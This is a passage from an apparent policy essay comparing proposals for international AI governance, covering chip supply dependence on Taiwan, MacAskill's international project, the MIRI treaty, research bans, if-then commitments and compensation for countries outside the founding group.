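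Taiwan further complicates supply because, according to O'Keefe, its chipmaker TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make it easier for China to join. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it does for its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the IAEA and the United States. Under either proposal, the body would depend on chips from a place with little or no say in its decisions.

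Buyers could probably trust such a body's promise of supply while they were on good terms with Washington, but in a dispute it would add little to the American promise. This is an inference from Tarapur and the present licensing rules. A body with several independent chip suppliers would be much better able to keep its promise.

### Objections and replies

MacAskill argues that allies would bring an international project money, researchers and a more secure supply of chips, and that a larger lead over competitors would give it time to slow down at dangerous moments. Involving several governments could also make it harder for one country's leaders to use AI to become dictators. Supporters of national control can object that the project would be slow, leak secrets and fall behind, and MacAskill accepts these as real drawbacks.

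He adds that the United States would still control most decisions, which makes the plan more acceptable in Washington but weakens the check on American power. He is unsure whether an international project would be better than well-regulated private development, partly because the project would concentrate power.

The MIRI plan requires more of the United States and acknowledges that the country would give up its lead. It argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this, and that governments could introduce the treaty in stages. It also concedes that the political will does not exist. Its justification depends heavily on the risk estimate, so a government that thinks the danger is remote has little reason to accept it.

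Advocates of open development have the most to lose from the same treaty, because it would ban some AI research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues call the research ban regrettable but necessary, arguing that better methods would eventually let ordinary computers train dangerous models. The treaty would still let people use already published models, but would prohibit retraining them with more than 10^23 operations.

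The paper also responds to the charge that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. It argues that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This is a reason to fear the alternative, but it does not make the treaty's surveillance safe. As safeguards, the paper suggests narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries.

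Hausenloy and colleagues concede to supporters of open research that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one laboratory. They would leave specialised systems, such as those for medical imaging, outside the monopoly. O'Keefe would exempt any model without dangerous capabilities.

Countries outside the founding group perhaps have the strongest complaint. MacAskill calls his list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks a small group may be the only feasible way to limit American control. He would compensate the other countries with the 10% of equity set aside for those in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. If 180 countries with 7.5 billion people qualified, a country of 50 million would get about 0.06%. It would also have no board seat, since seats are for countries with more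 than 1% of the investment.

The project's voting members would decide which outsiders were in good standing. Critics of the nuclear fuel banks objected to a similar arrangement. Under MacAskill's plan, a country that lost its standing would lose its share of the profits and all AI-related trade.

Hatz warns that restricting chips could deepen political divisions and even provoke an AI arms race. She and her co-author discuss an alternative, "if-then commitments", under which developers could continue unless tests found a dangerous capability that governments had agreed on beforehand. Countries would not have to qualify for chips, but the approach depends on tests that can reliably detect these capabilities.

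O'Keefe proposes offering poorer countries more benefits, such as cheap access to models, reserved computing capacity and cash, and letting them help design the offer. He acknowledges that some in the Global South think programmes like the IAEA's for sharing nuclear benefits fell short. He also worries that a country could take shared chips or model weights and then leave the agreement. Remote access would prevent that, but it would also let the supplier cut the country off immediately.
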